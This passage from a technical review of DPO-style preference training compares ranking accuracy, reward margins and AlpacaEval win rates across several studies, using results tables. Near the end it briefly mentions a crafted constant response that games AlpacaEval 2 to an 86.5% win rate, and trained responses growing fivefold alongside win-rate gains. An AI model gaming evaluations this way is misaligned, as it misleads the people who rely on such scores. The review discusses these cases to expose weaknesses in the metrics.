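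| Model | Measure | DPO | Equal sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reward accuracy | 71% | 79% | 71% |
| | Win rate against DPO | – | 57% | 64% |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.7% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward accuracy | 69% | 82% | 71% |
| | Win rate against DPO | – | 56% | 63% |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.4% | 12.9% | 14.6% |

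Equal sampling was 8 to 11 points more accurate than random sampling but had a lower win rate in all four comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues call this a trade-off between classifying and generating. With equal sampling, the 3B model ordered more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones. This raised the accuracy score because every pair counts equally, but the weak preferences may be mostly noise.

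"Trade-off" is a little strong, though, because the most accurate model still beat plain DPO in three of the four comparisons. The exception, 11.0% against 12.7%, is within the margin of error for 805 prompts. In the table, a large gain in accuracy improved results less than a change of emphasis that barely affected accuracy. Both new methods also trained on twice as many examples as DPO, which may account for part of their lead over it, but not for the difference between them.

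A smaller experiment distinguishes the two measures more clearly. Chittepu and colleagues took 7,500 preference pairs and used equal sampling to build 1 to 16 comparisons per pair. DPO trained on the same pairs had a reward accuracy of 64%.

| Comparisons per pair | Reward accuracy | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 67% | 68% |
| 4 | 65% | 77% |
| 8 | 64% | 75% |
| 16 | 63% | 69% |

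When the number of comparisons increased from one to four, win rate rose by 22 points while accuracy fell by two. With 16 comparisons, the model was slightly less accurate than DPO but still won 69% of the time. More comparisons also mean more updates, and DPO made only one pass through its 7,500 pairs, so longer training probably explains much of the rise. Even so, accuracy was a poor guide to response quality here, because it did not increase with an improvement this large, whatever the cause.

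The choice of test pairs also seems to matter. Chittepu and colleagues also scored their models on RewardBench, a collection of pairs from outside UltraFeedback, and measured how closely the size of each model's reward margins followed the rating gaps. From their published figures, we can calculate the rank correlation between each measure and win rate across the six variants they trained (the three above and three with other margins). A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

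| Measure | 3B, UltraRM | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, UltraRM | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Margin size against rating gap | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The comparison covers only six models, and most of the AlpacaEval scores for the 3B model are too close together to order reliably. Still, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs and margins of the right relative size both indicated response quality better than accuracy on pairs like those in training. All three measures use the reward margin, so the table provides no evidence about the sign of Δθ.

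### Which pairs lead to better responses

If the problem is that dataset pairs don't resemble the model's own output, pairs sampled from the model should help. Huang and Goyal (2025) tested this in *DCRM* by training small chat models with DPO on several datasets built from the same 60,000 prompts. The win rates are length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The size of Δref is its absolute value.

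| Source of the two responses | Llama 2 7B: size of Δref | Win rate | Llama 3.2 1B: size of Δref | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 12.6% | – | 14.2% |
| The model itself | 32 | 22.4% | 120 | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92 | 15.9% | 85 | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 159 | 15.5% | 176 | 19.4% |
| One each from Gemma and Mistral | 226 | 14.1% | 228 | 20.0% |
| Same pairs, Gemma always preferred | 226 | 13.3% | 228 | 10.3% |

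The model's own responses worked best for Llama 2, but Gemma's worked slightly better for Llama 3.2. In both cases the best dataset was the one with the smallest average Δref. Across a larger set of trained models, Huang and Goyal found that the gain in win rate correlated with the size of Δref (−0.55), the number of edits separating the responses (−0.51), and the quality gap as scored by a reward model (+0.43). Dividing a rescaled version of that gap by the sum of the first two measures gave a correlation of 0.59, which explains about a third of the variation between models.

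Pairs with a small Δref also flip most easily, so ranking accuracy and win rate could both rise on such data without either causing the other. Huang and Goyal went beyond correlation by selecting pairs that scored high on their combined measure, which improved performance across their settings. But that selection reduces both edit distance and Δref, so it doesn't isolate the reference model's contribution.

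The last row of the table shows the closest case in these experiments to a model that classifies well but writes badly. Gemma wrote every preferred response, so a model that recognised Gemma's style would order every pair as labelled. Huang and Goyal found stylistic differences, such as more emojis in the preferred responses, that carried over into the trained model's writing. The Llama 3.2 model ended up below its starting point. They don't report its accuracy on the pairs, so we can only infer that it classified them well.

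Training on a model's own responses isn't always enough, either. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over three rounds of DPO. In each round the model wrote several responses per prompt, and GPT-4o scored these and one of its own from 0 to 6. When they left out GPT-4o's response, so that every pair came from the model, the length-controlled win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, though the raw rate fell only from 41.8% to 40.9%. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons and wrote the responses Llama was compared against, so part of the difference may come from GPT-4o favouring answers that resemble its own.

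The same study, which reports runs from 2024, also varied the minimum rating gap a pair needed to be included in training. This gap is the difference in rated quality between the two responses in the data, and is separate from the reward margin and the target margin.

| Smallest rating gap | Pairs kept | Average rating of dispreferred responses | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
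| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates differ by at most 2.4 points, which is too little to rank the settings, because Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once and the sampling error alone is nearly that large. The number of pairs varies much more, falling by a factor of 82 from the loosest setting to the strictest. At their batch size of 32, the loosest setting gives about 4,600 updates in total and the strictest about 57, not counting pairs reused from earlier rounds. All five models beat the untrained one, which scored 31.7%.

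Either a wide rating gap makes each pair much more useful, or most of the extra pairs in the looser settings contributed little. The sweep can't separate these explanations because the gap and the amount of training change together. It also doesn't support aiming for larger reward margins. Tsai and colleagues point out that every pair starts each round with a reward margin of zero, whatever its rating gap, and they did not track how the margins or rankings then changed.

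### Why win rates from different papers do not compare

It would be convenient to settle the question by collecting ranking accuracies and win rates from many papers. The win rates don't allow it. Three papers report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO on the same starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| | Liu and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
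| Reward model that labelled the pairs | ArmoRM | PairRM | ArmoRM |
| Before preference training | – | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 40.3% | 25.1% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 44.7% | 25.9% |

DPO's score varies by 23 points. In the first paper it is higher than AMaPO's score of 46.1% in the second.

All three groups trained the model on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Deng and colleagues used PairRM to choose the best and worst of five responses, while Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used the same public dataset, labelled with ArmoRM. The difference in data may therefore explain some of the gap between 48.2% and 40.3%, but it cannot explain any of the larger gap between 48.2% and 25.1%.

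Much of the variation seems to come from the evaluation. The untrained model already scores 12.5 points higher in Deng and colleagues' paper than in Yang and colleagues', so training can't have caused most of the 15.2-point difference between their DPO models. On Arena-Hard, DPO scores 33.1% in Liu and colleagues' paper and 28.9% in Yang and colleagues', a gap of about four points, compared with 23 on AlpacaEval 2. If one DPO model were really that much better, the gap on Arena-Hard should be larger.

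The judge is one likely reason. Liu and colleagues used the benchmark's default GPT-4 Turbo judge, while Yang and colleagues used an older judge for their main results than for their later tests. The opponent matters just as much. One DPO model in Tsai and colleagues' study scored 37.0% against GPT-4o and 66.4% against an earlier GPT-4, with the same judge and 805 prompts.

Results also vary with tuning. Liu and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method on this model and reported the best result. Tsai and colleagues tried two, one ten times the other, and win rates changed by 5 to 10 points, which is more than most new losses gain over DPO.

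Results from different papers are hard to compare even after subtracting a common baseline. SimPO leads DPO by 5.5 points in the first paper, 4.4 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because the judge, opponent and data are the same, but they still depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

### Margin, ranking accuracy or neither

The argument for the reward margin comes from DPO's derivation, where the margin estimates how much better one response is than the other. Ranking accuracy discards that information. On both models Chittepu and colleagues tested, the variant with the best responses also had the margins that followed the rating gaps most closely. That supports aiming for margins of the right relative size rather than the largest possible margins. In Chen and colleagues' DPO run, the average margin kept growing after the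 win rate had begun to fall. Kruzhilov's two models had nearly identical validation losses but win rates 14 points apart, which also suggests that how well the margins fit the labels doesn't determine how well the model writes.

Ranking accuracy has the advantage of describing the model people sample from. Deng and colleagues call it "the paramount determinant" of success for methods like DPO. When they trained AMaPO on Llama 3 8B Base with different values of β, ranking accuracy and length-controlled win rate both rose until around β = 3 and then declined. HyPO also improved on DPO on both measures.

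Their comparison of methods gives less support to the idea that better ranking produces better responses. They tested DPO, SimPO, α-DPO and AMaPO on four starting models, which gives 24 pairwise comparisons. In 19 of these, the method with the higher accuracy on RM-Bench also had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. But 12 of the 19 involve DPO, which came last on both measures for every model. Among the other three methods, the more accurate one had the higher win rate in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would give. On Mistral 7B Base, for example, α-DPO was the most accurate method but had a lower win rate than SimPO. Accuracy may be enough to identify a weak method but not precise enough to choose between stronger ones.

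The mismatch between ranking accuracy and win rate is even clearer with noisy labels. When Luo and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, DPO ranked more of the clean held-out pairs correctly than RW-DPO did but had a far lower win rate.

A developer could select models by win rate instead of ranking accuracy or reward margin. Win rate measures generated text directly, and it would have shown the decline in Chen and colleagues' run. It is slower, since the model has to write new responses at each checkpoint and a judge has to read them. A few hundred prompts are also too few to detect small changes. Win rate can mislead, too. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a "model" that gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. In their own runs with Mistral 7B, three rounds of training raised the win rate against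 GPT-4o from 6.8% to 18.4%, while the average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. They could not establish how much of the gain came from better answers.

None of these experiments varies ranking accuracy while holding the distance from the reference model fixed, so they don't show whether correcting more pairs in itself improves responses. Researchers could train the same starting model separately with DPO and HyPO, choose checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the reference model but different ranking accuracies, and ask several unrelated judges to compare the responses. Repeating this at a small and a large divergence would show whether the reversal that Chen and colleagues observed comes from the ranking or the distance.
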